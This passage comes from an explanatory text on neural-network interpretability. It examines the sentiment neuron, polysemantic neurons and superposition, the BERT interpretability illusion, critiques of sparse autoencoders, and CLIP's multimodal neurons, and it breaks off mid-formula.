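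Chada repeated the experiment and got similar results. When he set the unit to positive and started the text with "I can't", the model produced a sentence about someone who couldn't wait to try the other flavours. As in the original experiment, some of his other samples did not match the chosen sentiment.

Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, provide a proper count. They were studying how easily someone could produce fake reviews, and trained a model of the same design. They took 1,000 real reviews from each of two collections, Amazon and Yelp, and had the model generate 20 new reviews from each one. A separate classifier, which was right about 96% of the time on real reviews, then checked whether each new review had the same sentiment as the original:

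| Method | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Model left alone | 63.2% | 71.0% |
| Sentiment unit clamped | 70.7% | 70.1% |

Clamping raised the share by 7.5 points on Amazon, far more than the uncertainty in the figures, but made no detectable difference on Yelp. Even with the unit clamped, about three in ten of the new reviews had the wrong sentiment, so OpenAI's description of the unit as "a direct dial" was too strong, at least for this version of the model.

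The comparison probably understates the unit's influence. The model had already processed a real review with the desired sentiment, so much of its state favored that sentiment before anyone changed the unit. Setting the unit to negative after a positive review, or the reverse, would have better tested how much it can counteract the rest of the network.

Clamping also can't show how much the model relies on the unit in normal use. The unit's output *h* is the product of a gate below 1 and a hyperbolic tangent between −1 and 1, so it can approach 1 or −1 but never reach them. The researchers held it beyond this natural range throughout a review. A unit that normally has a small effect could have a large one under these conditions.

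### Reproductions

A later version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, submitted for a 2018 conference, addresses the possibility that a single network developed such a unit by chance. Radford and colleagues trained a second model with the same settings but expressed its weights in a different mathematical form. They used a separate set of reviews to pick its best unit, which scored 92.42% on the IMDB test, compared with 92.30% for the original unit.

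The chip maker NVIDIA rebuilt the model to show how fast its hardware could train it. Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Language Modeling*, cut the training time from a month to under four hours by using 128 graphics processors. They tested the model on IMDB and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains single sentences from film reviews. A probe on all the units of the fastest version scored 90.1% on SST and 90.4% on IMDB. Versions trained on fewer processors scored 90.3% to 91.2% on SST and 92.1% to 92.7% on IMDB, close to the original's 91.8% and 92.9%.

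Puri and colleagues reported no score for a single unit. But their code, published as NVIDIA's *sentiment discovery*, includes a step that fits a second classifier to only the most relevant neurons, one by default.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained another copy and again found one unit with a weight that stood out. In both their copy and NVIDIA's, the unit had the opposite sign to OpenAI's, so its value was low for positive reviews. The sign is arbitrary. Reversing the signs of all the weights that determine a unit's *u* also reverses the signs of its cell state and output. If we then reverse the signs of the weights that the rest of the network applies to that output, every prediction stays the same, so training favors neither sign.

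A strong sentiment unit developed repeatedly in networks that different teams trained with different software, but all the networks had the same design and learned from Amazon reviews. OpenAI said it believed the phenomenon is a general property of certain large networks trained to predict the next step of their input. The reproductions are too similar to test that. Evidence about sentiment in transformers, which have since replaced the LSTM in most language models, has to come from other experiments.

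### Why one unit?

Radford and colleagues called it an open question why the model had represented sentiment so neatly, and offered some guesses. One is that sentiment is useful for predicting reviews. Suppose that "I would" continues with "recommend" in 80% of favourable reviews and with "avoid" in the other 20%, that the shares are reversed in hostile reviews, and that there are equally many of both. A model with no information about sentiment has to give each continuation 50%, which costs one bit. A model that can tell the two kinds of review apart can give 80% to the likelier continuation, and its average cost is

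$$-0.8\log_2 0.8-0.2\log_2 0.2\approx 0.72\ \text{bits}$$

It saves 0.28 bits whenever such a choice comes up, and reviews are full of them.

Radford and colleagues also pointed to earlier work by Karpathy and colleagues, who in 2015 had described LSTM language models with units that indicate whether the text is inside a quotation, or how far along a line it is. These units help with prediction too, because a model can't reliably predict a closing quotation mark without some record that a quotation is open. Radford and colleagues thought the sentiment unit was in many ways a scaled-up example of this, though sentiment is harder to detect than a quotation mark because no single character signals it.

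Usefulness explains why the model represents sentiment, but a direction spread over hundreds of units would work just as well for prediction. Radford and colleagues suggested that sentiment is concentrated in one unit because of the LSTM's update rule, in which each unit multiplies its stored number by its own gates. A weighted sum of ten units would survive a long sentence only if all ten forget gates stayed suitably open, while a single unit needs only one such gate. In terms of the rotation experiments on AlexNet, the gates make single units a natural place to store information, because adjusting the next layer can't generally turn a rotated LSTM back into an ordinary one. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by comparing networks with and without such gates.

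### Removing the unit from the probe

Adding the other 4,095 units to the probe raised accuracy by only 0.58 points, but this does not fully support the inference about "a single scalar". The other units may hold almost no information about sentiment, or they may hold plenty that duplicates what the sentiment unit supplies. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires fitting a probe without the sentiment unit.

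Donnelly and Roegiest did this with the weights that OpenAI had released. They used SST, IMDB and two more collections of short texts: MR, sentences from film reviews, and CR, sentences from product reviews. Each time they fitted a new probe, first to all the units, then to all except the sentiment neuron, and finally to the sentiment neuron alone:

| Units available to the probe | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
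|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowered the score by at most 0.66 points. On all four collections, the remaining units together scored higher than the sentiment neuron alone, so they also contain information about sentiment.

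The last row also shows that IMDB was the most favourable collection for the original claim. The neuron alone made 11% more errors than all the units together on IMDB, and between 24% and 39% more on the collections of short texts. "Almost all" is therefore a fair description of the neuron's share on IMDB but a generous one elsewhere. Perhaps the long IMDB reviews repeat their verdict so often that even an imperfect running estimate usually ends up right.

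Radford and colleagues' measurement and this one don't contradict each other. Write *S* for the sentiment of a review, *U* for the value of the sentiment unit and *R* for the values of all the rest. The total information about *S* can be split in two ways:

$$I(S;U,R)=I(S;U)+I(S;R\mid U)=I(S;R)+I(S;U\mid R)$$

*I*(*S*; *R* | *U*) is the information about *S* that the other units add once *U* is available. Radford and colleagues found that it was small on IMDB. Donnelly and Roegiest found that *I*(*S*; *U* | *R*), what the unit adds to the rest, is small as well. Both can be true if *U* and *R* mostly carry the same information about *S*. Both teams measured the accuracy of linear probes, which is only a rough stand-in for information. It was a mistake to treat a small *I*(*S*; *R* | *U*) as proof that *R* contained little information about *S*.

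Donnelly and Roegiest also wrote that the neuron appears to hinder the classifier on SST, where accuracy rose from 91.76% to 91.87% without it. SST has fewer than 2,000 test sentences, so the difference is about two sentences. They then left out each of the 4,096 neurons in turn, and the best result was 92.15%, a gain of around seven sentences. The best of 4,096 attempts will usually look a little better than the starting point by luck, and the neuron whose removal gave that result was hardly better than chance when used alone. Leaving out several of the supposedly harmful neurons together brought no substantial improvement, as one would expect if the gains were luck.

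### One neuron against a hundred

Some of the remaining sentiment information is in other single neurons. When Donnelly and Roegiest fitted a separate classifier to every neuron, they found some that performed about as well as the sentiment neuron on both SST and IMDB, along with many that were of little use. Chada may have come across one of the useful ones. When he clamped unit 801 at −1, the model produced a very positive film review, and he suspected that the unit was linked to sentiment. A single positive review is weak evidence, though, because the model was trained mostly on positive reviews.

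Much of the information about sentiment is also spread across many neurons. Donnelly and Roegiest chose 100 neurons at random, fitted a probe to them on SST, and repeated this 1,000 times. The scores formed roughly a bell curve, and the sentiment neuron's 88.52% lay in its lower tail, so most of the random sets did better. The sentiment neuron can't explain this, because only about 24 of the 1,000 sets would be expected to include it.

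In another test, Donnelly and Roegiest removed neurons one at a time, starting with those weighted highest in the full probe. Accuracy reached the sentiment neuron's level when about 100 were left and then dropped steeply. This would be remarkable if the last 100 were the least important neurons, but they don't say whether they ranked the weights by absolute value or by signed value. Ranking by signed value would leave the most negative weights until last, and a neuron with a large negative weight is as informative as one with a large positive weight.

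They correctly concluded from these results that a meaningful amount of information about sentiment lies outside the neuron. They also presented the random sets as surpassing it, but that comparison is uneven because a probe with 100 inputs can combine a lot of weak evidence. If 100 neurons each classified a sentence correctly 56% of the time, with independent errors, the number of correct votes would average 56 with a standard deviation of about 5, so a majority vote would be right about 89% of the time. That matches the sentiment neuron's accuracy. Real neurons make overlapping errors, so each would have to be more accurate than this to reach the same result. Even so, the random sets could easily have outperformed the sentiment neuron without containing a single good sentiment detector.

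The same result can be read as evidence that the sentiment neuron is unusually informative. Most neurons perform much worse, and it takes on the order of 100 ordinary ones to match it. A fairer test would compare single neurons with each other, as in the separate classifiers, or compare random sets that include the sentiment neuron with random sets that don't.

### A review that ends with "Wonderful"

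Donnelly and Roegiest also suspected that the final cell states depend too much on the last words of a review. They added "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of the test reviews and kept the original labels. For comparison, they fitted a probe to each unit's average over the whole text:

| Test reviews | SST, final state | SST, average | IMDB, final state | IMDB, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 91.76% | 88.03% | 92.28% | 92.82% |
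| "Wonderful" added | 52.17% | 89.13% | 91.16% | 92.87% |
| "Terrible" added | 72.16% | 89.02% | 90.69% | 92.91% |
| Ten positive words added | not tested | not tested | 50.30% | 89.73% |
| Ten negative words added | not tested | not tested | 53.17% | 92.68% |

The drop to 52.17% means the probe labelled almost everything as positive. If half the sentences are positive and the probe still labels all of those correctly, it gets only about 4% of the negative ones right. A single word had little effect on the IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, but ten words lowered accuracy there as much as one did on SST.

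These figures are for probes on all 4,096 units. Donnelly and Roegiest gave no separate figure for the sentiment neuron, so they showed the weakness only for the final state as a whole, though the neuron very probably shares it. Radford and colleagues described the neuron as an estimate of the local sentiment, updated as the text goes on. OpenAI observed that strong words such as "horrendous" shift its value sharply, and that the value often changes most at the end of a sentence. In one example about something that "got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence.

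This behaviour is sensible for a language model, because the tone of the latest sentence is often more useful for predicting the next few words than the verdict of the whole review. After "Wonderful", a cheerful continuation is likely. A person might well read a lone "Wonderful" after a string of complaints as sarcasm, but the unit already handled sarcasm poorly in Chada's examples. The neuron is better described as tracking the tone of recent text than as storing a judgement on the product.

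Donnelly and Roegiest also gave a probe both the final states and the averages, and it scored 93.86% on IMDB, compared with 92.28% for the final states alone. Some information about sentiment is therefore present while the model processes a review but no longer available to a linear probe at the end. Radford and colleagues compared their unit only with the final state.

Between 30% and 40% of the misclassified reviews were the same for probes of the final states and probes of the averages. Many of those that Donnelly and Roegiest looked at express an opinion indirectly, for instance by listing the famous writers and directors one would have to put in a blender to get such a film.

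### Does the language model need the unit?

Donnelly and Roegiest call their experiment an ablation, but they removed the neuron only from the inputs of a retrained probe and left the language model intact. As with neuron A in the toy network, the result shows that the information is redundant, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the neuron.

The removal doesn't even show that the other 4,095 units could have provided the information by themselves. In an LSTM, every unit's output feeds into the calculation for all the units at the next byte. Some of the other units may carry information about sentiment because they received it from the sentiment neuron earlier in the review, and removing the neuron from the final list of numbers leaves that information in place.

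Radford and colleagues, Donnelly and Roegiest, and Puri and colleagues do not report deleting the unit inside the running language model. The clamping results are therefore the only evidence here about whether the model uses it. They show that later calculations respond to the unit, at least at extreme values, but they don't show how much worse the model would predict reviews without it.

In such an experiment, the unit's average would be a poor replacement value because it falls between the peaks for positive and negative reviews. The unit's values from another review, chosen at random, would work better. Researchers could then measure the rise in bits per byte, both overall and at the points where sentiment affects the next word. The overall figure could easily hide the damage, because most bytes in a review complete a word that its first letters have already made predictable. An overall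 figure hid similar damage when a single scene class collapsed in an image classifier.

They could also disable the sentiment neuron, record the other units, and fit a new probe to those recordings. If the probe's accuracy on IMDB stayed near the 91.77% that Donnelly and Roegiest measured, the rest of the network must compute sentiment independently of the neuron. A large fall would mean that much of the apparent redundancy had come from the neuron itself.

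## Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Radford and colleagues showed that their unit responds to sentiment in reviews, but they published no search for other things that activate it. Similar searches in image networks have found neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls polysemantic. For example, neuron 4e:55, number 55 in layer mixed4e of the image classifier InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

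### The cat-and-car neuron

Very different pictures may have something in common, so a neuron that responds to them isn't necessarily polysemantic. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an earlier article on the same network, describes a neuron that responds mostly to the texture of fur, though at first it seems to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. One of the photographs that activate it shows a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Similarly, 4e:55 might respond to some shape that cats and cars share, such as two round spots side by side.

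To check this, the researchers synthesized pictures that excite the neuron, as Le and colleagues had done for their face neuron. Without limits, this method tends to produce fine, noisy patterns that excite the neuron but don't look like anything. Slightly shifting, rotating or resizing the picture before each step suppresses these patterns.

One search usually produces one picture, which may show only one of the things the neuron responds to. The researchers therefore synthesized several pictures together and also maximised a "diversity term":

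$$C=-\sum_a\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{G_a\cdot G_b}{\lVert G_a\rVert\,\lVert G_b\rVert}$$

*G*ₐ is a list of numbers that records how strongly each pair of neurons in a layer is active at the same places in picture *a*. The fraction is 1 if two pictures have the same pattern of paired activity and smaller if the patterns differ, so the term rewards differences. With this term, some of the pictures produced for the fur neuron had no eyes, and those for 4e:55 showed cats, foxes and cars.

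A photograph of a car also contains a road, some sky and perhaps a driver, and any of these could be what activates the neuron. A picture synthesized to activate the neuron contains much less incidental detail. Olah and colleagues saw the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and shiny car fronts in the synthesized pictures for 4e:55, and concluded that the neuron isn't responding to some subtle shared feature. If two round spots were enough to activate it, the search would have been unlikely to produce whiskers in one picture and shiny bodywork in another.

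The diversity term weakens this argument a little, because it rewards differences whether or not they excite the neuron. *Feature Visualization* warns that the term can add unrelated details, such as eyes. Measuring the neuron's response to the suspected shared shape alone would be a more direct test.

The network's weights provide separate evidence that it mixes unrelated things. In an earlier layer, mixed4c, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars from windows positioned above wheels. The next layer spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping a separate car neuron. The network had already separated cars from dogs one layer earlier, so the mixture can't be due to difficulty in telling them apart.

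### Why the top pictures can miss a second meaning

Suppose a neuron's activation is between 5 and 10 for cats and between 2 and 4 for cars. In a dataset with 720 cats, the 60 pictures that activate it most will all show cats, even though it responds to every car. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports neurons like this in small artificial networks. Each had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others, so its strongest activations made it look as if it responded to only one thing. The paper notes that many neurons in language models also seem to have a clear meaning at their highest activations but respond to other things at lower ones.

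The second meaning can also be missing from the list because the dataset contains few examples of it. If the dataset has no pictures of cars, even a neuron that responds more strongly to cars than to cats will look like a cat neuron. Researchers can guard against missing weaker responses by sampling pictures from the whole range of activations, and against gaps in the dataset by using more varied data.

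### Storing three features in two neurons

Olah and colleagues suggested that networks mix features to save neurons. They called this superposition, and Elhage and colleagues studied it in networks small enough to understand completely. A layer uses superposition if it represents more features than it has neurons, which forces the features to have overlapping directions. (A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a cat.)

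Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to store three features: cat, car and lamp. We can represent each feature by an arrow of length 1, with the arrows at angles of 30, 150 and 270 degrees. The coordinates of the arrows are then (0.87, 0.5), (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1). If several features are present, the layer adds their arrows. To read a feature back, the next layer takes the dot product of the sum with that feature's arrow and replaces a negative result with zero:

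$$h=\sum_i x_i w_i,\qquad x_i'=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot h)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if not, *w*ᵢ is its arrow, *h* is the pair of neuron values and *x*ᵢ′ is the value read back. (Elhage and colleagues also add a constant to each result before removing negatives.)

| Present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat read back | Car read back | Lamp read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
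| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 2 has the value 0.5 for both a cat and a car, so someone studying only that neuron would find that it responds to two unrelated things. But the full layer still distinguishes them. For a cat alone, the dot product with the car arrow is −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5, which becomes zero. The readout is exact when only one feature is present. When two are present, each is read out at half strength, and when all three are present, the arrows cancel out and the information is lost.

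Superposition is therefore useful only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. Suppose that each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the others. The total squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 when two features are present and 3 when all three are, so the average error is

$$3p^2(1-p)\times 0.5+p^3\times 3=1.5\,p^2(1+p)$$

The alternative is to give two features a neuron each and always guess *p* for the third, which has an average error of *p*(1 − *p*). If each feature appears in 1% of pictures, superposition has an error of 0.00015 and the alternative has an error of 0.0099, about 65 times as much. If each feature appears in half of the pictures, superposition has the larger error, 0.56 compared with 0.25. The two methods have the same error when *p* is one third.

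Elhage and colleagues found that storage depended on sparsity in the same way when networks learned how to arrange the features themselves. They trained networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, they stored four features in two opposing pairs. At 90%, they stored all five in a pentagon. Networks that didn't replace negative outputs with zero never stored more features than they had dimensions.

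Strictly speaking, these two dimensions aren't neurons. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle would leave the results unchanged, so nothing ties a feature to either axis. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks in which the hidden layer itself replaces negative values with zero, so that rotation would change the results. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature as long as the features were present at least half of the time. As the features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic. When the features were present at most 4% of the time, each one corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if each feature has its own pair, each neuron responds to four features.

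At intermediate levels of sparsity, the same layer contained both kinds of neuron, and the most important features tended to have their own neuron. This may help explain the sentiment neuron. Nearly every review has a tone, and knowing it helps predict the text throughout, so sentiment is both common and important. But an LSTM works very differently from these toy networks, so this explanation is tentative.

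Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", but their results fit some observations of real networks. Polysemantic neurons are more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, where features such as floppy ears are rarer than the edges that early layers detect. *Feature Visualization* notes in its appendix that neurons that each respond to several unrelated concepts start to appear in layer 4d. CLIP also has polysemantic neurons. In a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues, cited in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, neurons of a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns each.

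However, a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that the layer had too few neurons. In the rotated layer described earlier, two neurons stored two features, but each responded to both. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that polysemanticity can also arise by accident during training, from noise or from a penalty that keeps most activations near zero. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Lecomte and colleagues argue that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

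### A BERT neuron with three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the dataset. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences came from questions on the website Quora, Wikipedia passages used for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT adds a marker to the start of each sentence, and the researchers summarized each sentence with the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer computes for that marker.

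Neuron 221 responded to different things in different datasets. The Quora questions that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as talks about a new football stadium. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. A researcher with only one of these datasets could easily have named the neuron after the pattern in that dataset.

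To find out how common this is, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how they had been chosen. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a randomly chosen neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction, and others were simply random sentences. Two annotators judged whether each set had a pattern:

| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
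|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Bolukbasi and colleagues don't report the share of neurons whose meaning changed from one dataset to another, and the 80% doesn't measure it. The closest figure they give is an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. This can't be converted into that share, partly because annotators could find more than one pattern in a single set.

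Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. First, the datasets are very different. A simple classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from using its 768 numbers, so the top sentences in each dataset come from different regions of BERT's space. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the top ten in any direction are often close together and share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. Third, people are inclined to see patterns. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

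Some neurons had a more stable relationship to words. The researchers divided each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within each dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four datasets. That is still about four times what we would expect if the datasets were unrelated, so some of the structure is general, but most is specific to particular datasets.

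These results don't apply directly to the famous neurons. The 768 numbers come from a running total that every layer of BERT adds to, and no activation function acts on them individually. Elhage and colleagues cite this part of a language model as one where individual axes have no special status, so it's unsurprising that neurons and random directions gave similar results. The sentiment neuron, however, has its own gates, and AlexNet's neurons matched human concepts better than random directions did. The warning about datasets still applies to the famous neurons, because a list of top examples can only show what the dataset contains.

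A more varied dataset helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) reports on neurons that predict particular words, using the Pile, a large mixture of texts. The top examples for each neuron came from at least two parts of the mixture, which makes a consistent pattern more meaningful. However, if a neuron reached its highest values only in one kind of text, all its top examples could still come from one part of the mixture.

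### Sparse autoencoders as a remedy

Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to analyse. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, that single connection represents 25 possible relationships. Elhage and colleagues described three possible solutions: train networks without superposition, train an ordinary network and then find its overlapping feature directions, or combine the two approaches.

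Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the main attempt to find the directions afterwards. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations *x* as a much longer list *z*, in which most entries are zero, and to reconstruct *x* from that list. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard objective, which training minimises:

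$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_x\Big[\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\Big],\qquad \hat x=\sum_j z_j d_j+b$$

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity by summing the sizes of the entries in *z*. Each entry *z*ⱼ has its own direction *d*ⱼ, which the SAE learns, and *b* is a constant. Le and colleagues' 2012 objective also combined a reconstruction error with a penalty on activity, but they used it to train the network itself, while an SAE learns from the activations of a network that is already trained.

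In the toy example, the arrows for cat, car and lamp add up to zero, so an SAE that has learned them can reconstruct a cat's activations exactly as either one cat, or 1.5 cats, half a car and half a lamp. The penalty is 1 for the first reconstruction and 2.5 for the second, so training favours the first, which is the correct description. If the SAE finds the right directions, each entry in *z* corresponds to one feature, even though neuron 2 responds to both cats and cars.

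With real networks, nobody knows the right directions in advance, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 entries and the correct number active. In a realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Yet three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost exclusively the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% in an easier version where all features were equally common. SAEs can therefore find the true features under some conditions, but reconstructing the data well doesn't show that they have found them.

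Korznikov and colleagues also compared normal SAEs with three partly random versions on the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In the first version, the directions *d*ⱼ stayed fixed at random values. In the second, the weights that determine when each entry becomes active were fixed in the same way. In the third, the directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. On scales where 1 is best, the partly random versions scored 0.87, against 0.90 for normal SAEs, on an automated test of how well descriptions written by a language model predict when the entries are active. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for finding known concepts with a few entries, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing specific facts in the model's output.

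A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. This doesn't mean that the normal SAEs learned nothing, since each direction in the third version could turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room to learn in a space with 2,304 dimensions.

The tests have problems too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, the usual collection of tests for SAEs. Two of them measure the effect of deleting selected entries, and at some settings their scores fell as the SAEs received more training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. When Chanin compared four similar SAEs, only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven just measured reconstruction. An improvement reported for a new type of SAE may therefore be noise.

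Korznikov and colleagues list further criticisms from 2025: SAEs don't faithfully represent the model's computations, generalise poorly to new tasks, do worse than other methods in practical applications, and give results that depend heavily on the random starting point. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the part of the activations an SAE fails to reconstruct has no interpretation. It also reports that ordinary neurons can do as well as SAE entries for tracing how a model reaches an answer.

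SAE entries can also be polysemantic. One cause is absorption, in which a general entry does not respond to cases that a more specific entry covers. For example, an entry for animals might respond to every animal except dogs because another entry responds to dogs. An SAE entry named after its top examples therefore needs much the same checks as a neuron.

### What a second meaning changes

Suppose a neuron detects cats well on one dataset, and someone then discovers that it also responds to cars. The original hit rate and false-alarm rate are still correct for that dataset, but they may not apply to others. If the neuron responds to 80% of cats, 80% of cars and nothing else, then in a collection with 1,000 cats and ten cars it has 800 hits and eight false alarms, for a precision of 99%. In a set of street photographs with 100 cats and 2,000 cars, it has 80 hits and 1,600 false alarms, for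 a precision of 5%.

Superposition makes this problem worse than it would be if neurons combined features at random. In the toy networks, features that never occurred together tended to share dimensions, because they couldn't interfere with each other. Olah and colleagues point out that InceptionV1 can combine dogs and cars safely as long as the two don't appear together. A dataset collected to study one concept therefore probably contains few examples of whatever else the neuron responds to.

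Because 4e:55 responds to cats and cars, deleting it could harm the network's recognition of both, and holding it at a high value would add evidence for both. If accuracy on cats dropped after deletion, that would show that the network uses the neuron for cats, but not that it uses it only for cats.

A network can still distinguish the two concepts that a polysemantic neuron responds to, because later layers can combine the neuron with others. In the toy example, neuron 1 is positive for a cat and negative for a car, which resolves the ambiguity in neuron 2. The original finding isn't an accident either, because the neuron does respond to cats and the network may rely on that response.

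A neuron may have a second meaning that no one has found. Olah and colleagues used seven methods to study neurons that detect curves, and rebuilt the neurons by setting the weights by hand. They still wrote that their arguments don't fully exclude "some rare secondary case" in which the neurons respond to something else. The published tests of the sentiment neuron cover mostly reviews, so a second meaning is much harder to exclude. The accuracy figure for the 2012 cat neuron doesn't show whether the false alarms came from a second meaning, from animals that look like cats, or from a mixture of unrelated pictures.

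## CLIP's person and concept neurons of 2021

In March 2021, Goh and colleagues described many neurons in CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on pictures and their captions. They called these neurons multimodal because each responds to its subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the printed word "spider". It makes sense to call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to both cats and cars, which have little in common. The spider neuron is harder to classify, because the pictures look nothing like one another but a person sees the connection immediately.

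### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP contains two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million pictures from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. (The first author is the Radford of the sentiment neuron.)

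Each training step uses *N* = 32,768 pictures and their captions. If *u*ᵢ is the list for picture *i* and *v*ⱼ the list for caption *j*, both scaled to length 1, then training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right],\qquad s_{ij}=\alpha\,u_i\cdot v_j$$

The first fraction is the probability that CLIP gives to the right caption for picture *i*, and the second is the probability that it gives to the right picture for caption *i*. CLIP learns the scale α during training, up to a limit of 100. A large α turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. For example, if α is 100 and a picture has a dot product of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.28 with the only other caption, the scores are 30 and 28, and the right caption gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%.

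The trained model can classify pictures without further training. To tell meerkats from iPods, a user writes the captions "a photo of a meerkat" and "a photo of an iPod" and checks which caption is closer to the picture. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

Captions often name people and places, so recognising them helps CLIP match pictures to captions. Radford and colleagues' method of collecting data also favoured well-known names. They searched for pictures whose text contained any of 500,000 queries, which included the titles of all Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume, and kept up to 20,000 pictures for each query.

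Goh and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four versions of CLIP, mainly the mid-sized RN50x4, which has 2,560 neurons in that layer. A single final step then pools the layer's activations from all positions in the picture into the list of numbers that CLIP compares with the caption. When Goh and colleagues write that a neuron responds to text, they mean words visible in the picture, for instance on a sign. The caption goes through a separate encoder and never reaches these neurons.

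CLIP reads printed words fairly well. In the CLIP paper, Radford and colleagues turned the film-review sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank into images and trained a linear classifier on the image encoder's output. The classifier classified the sentiment correctly 80.5% of the time, compared with about 92% for the 2017 language model, which received the sentences as text.

### The Spider-Man neuron

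Goh and his colleague Michael Petrov found the first multimodal neuron, number 244 in RN50x4, while looking through the pictures that activate each neuron most. The article compares it with the Halle Berry cell from the 2005 patient study and with a neuron for people in the older image classifier InceptionV1:

| Pictures shown | Halle Berry cell | CLIP neuron 244 | InceptionV1 neuron 483 |
|---|---|---|---|
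| Photographs | Berry, including in costume | Spider-Man in costume, and spiders | People's faces |
| Drawings | Sketches of Berry | Spider-Man, and spider-themed icons | No significant response to drawn faces |
| Written words | "Halle Berry" | "spider" and others | No significant response |

Neuron 244 responds to drawings and words, so it does not detect some texture or shape found only in photographs. The article's own examples show that this "Spider-Man neuron" does not respond to Spider-Man alone. It also responds to real spiders, to Peter Parker (the man behind the mask), and to other heroes and villains from the films and comics.

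Goh and colleagues published neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate for this neuron. To name neurons, they looked at the dataset pictures that activate each one most, the English words that activate it most when printed as a picture, and pictures synthesized to excite it. For the synthesized pictures they developed a method that steers the search towards a chosen theme, such as faces or logos. It maximises

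$$f(g(x))+w\cdot\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

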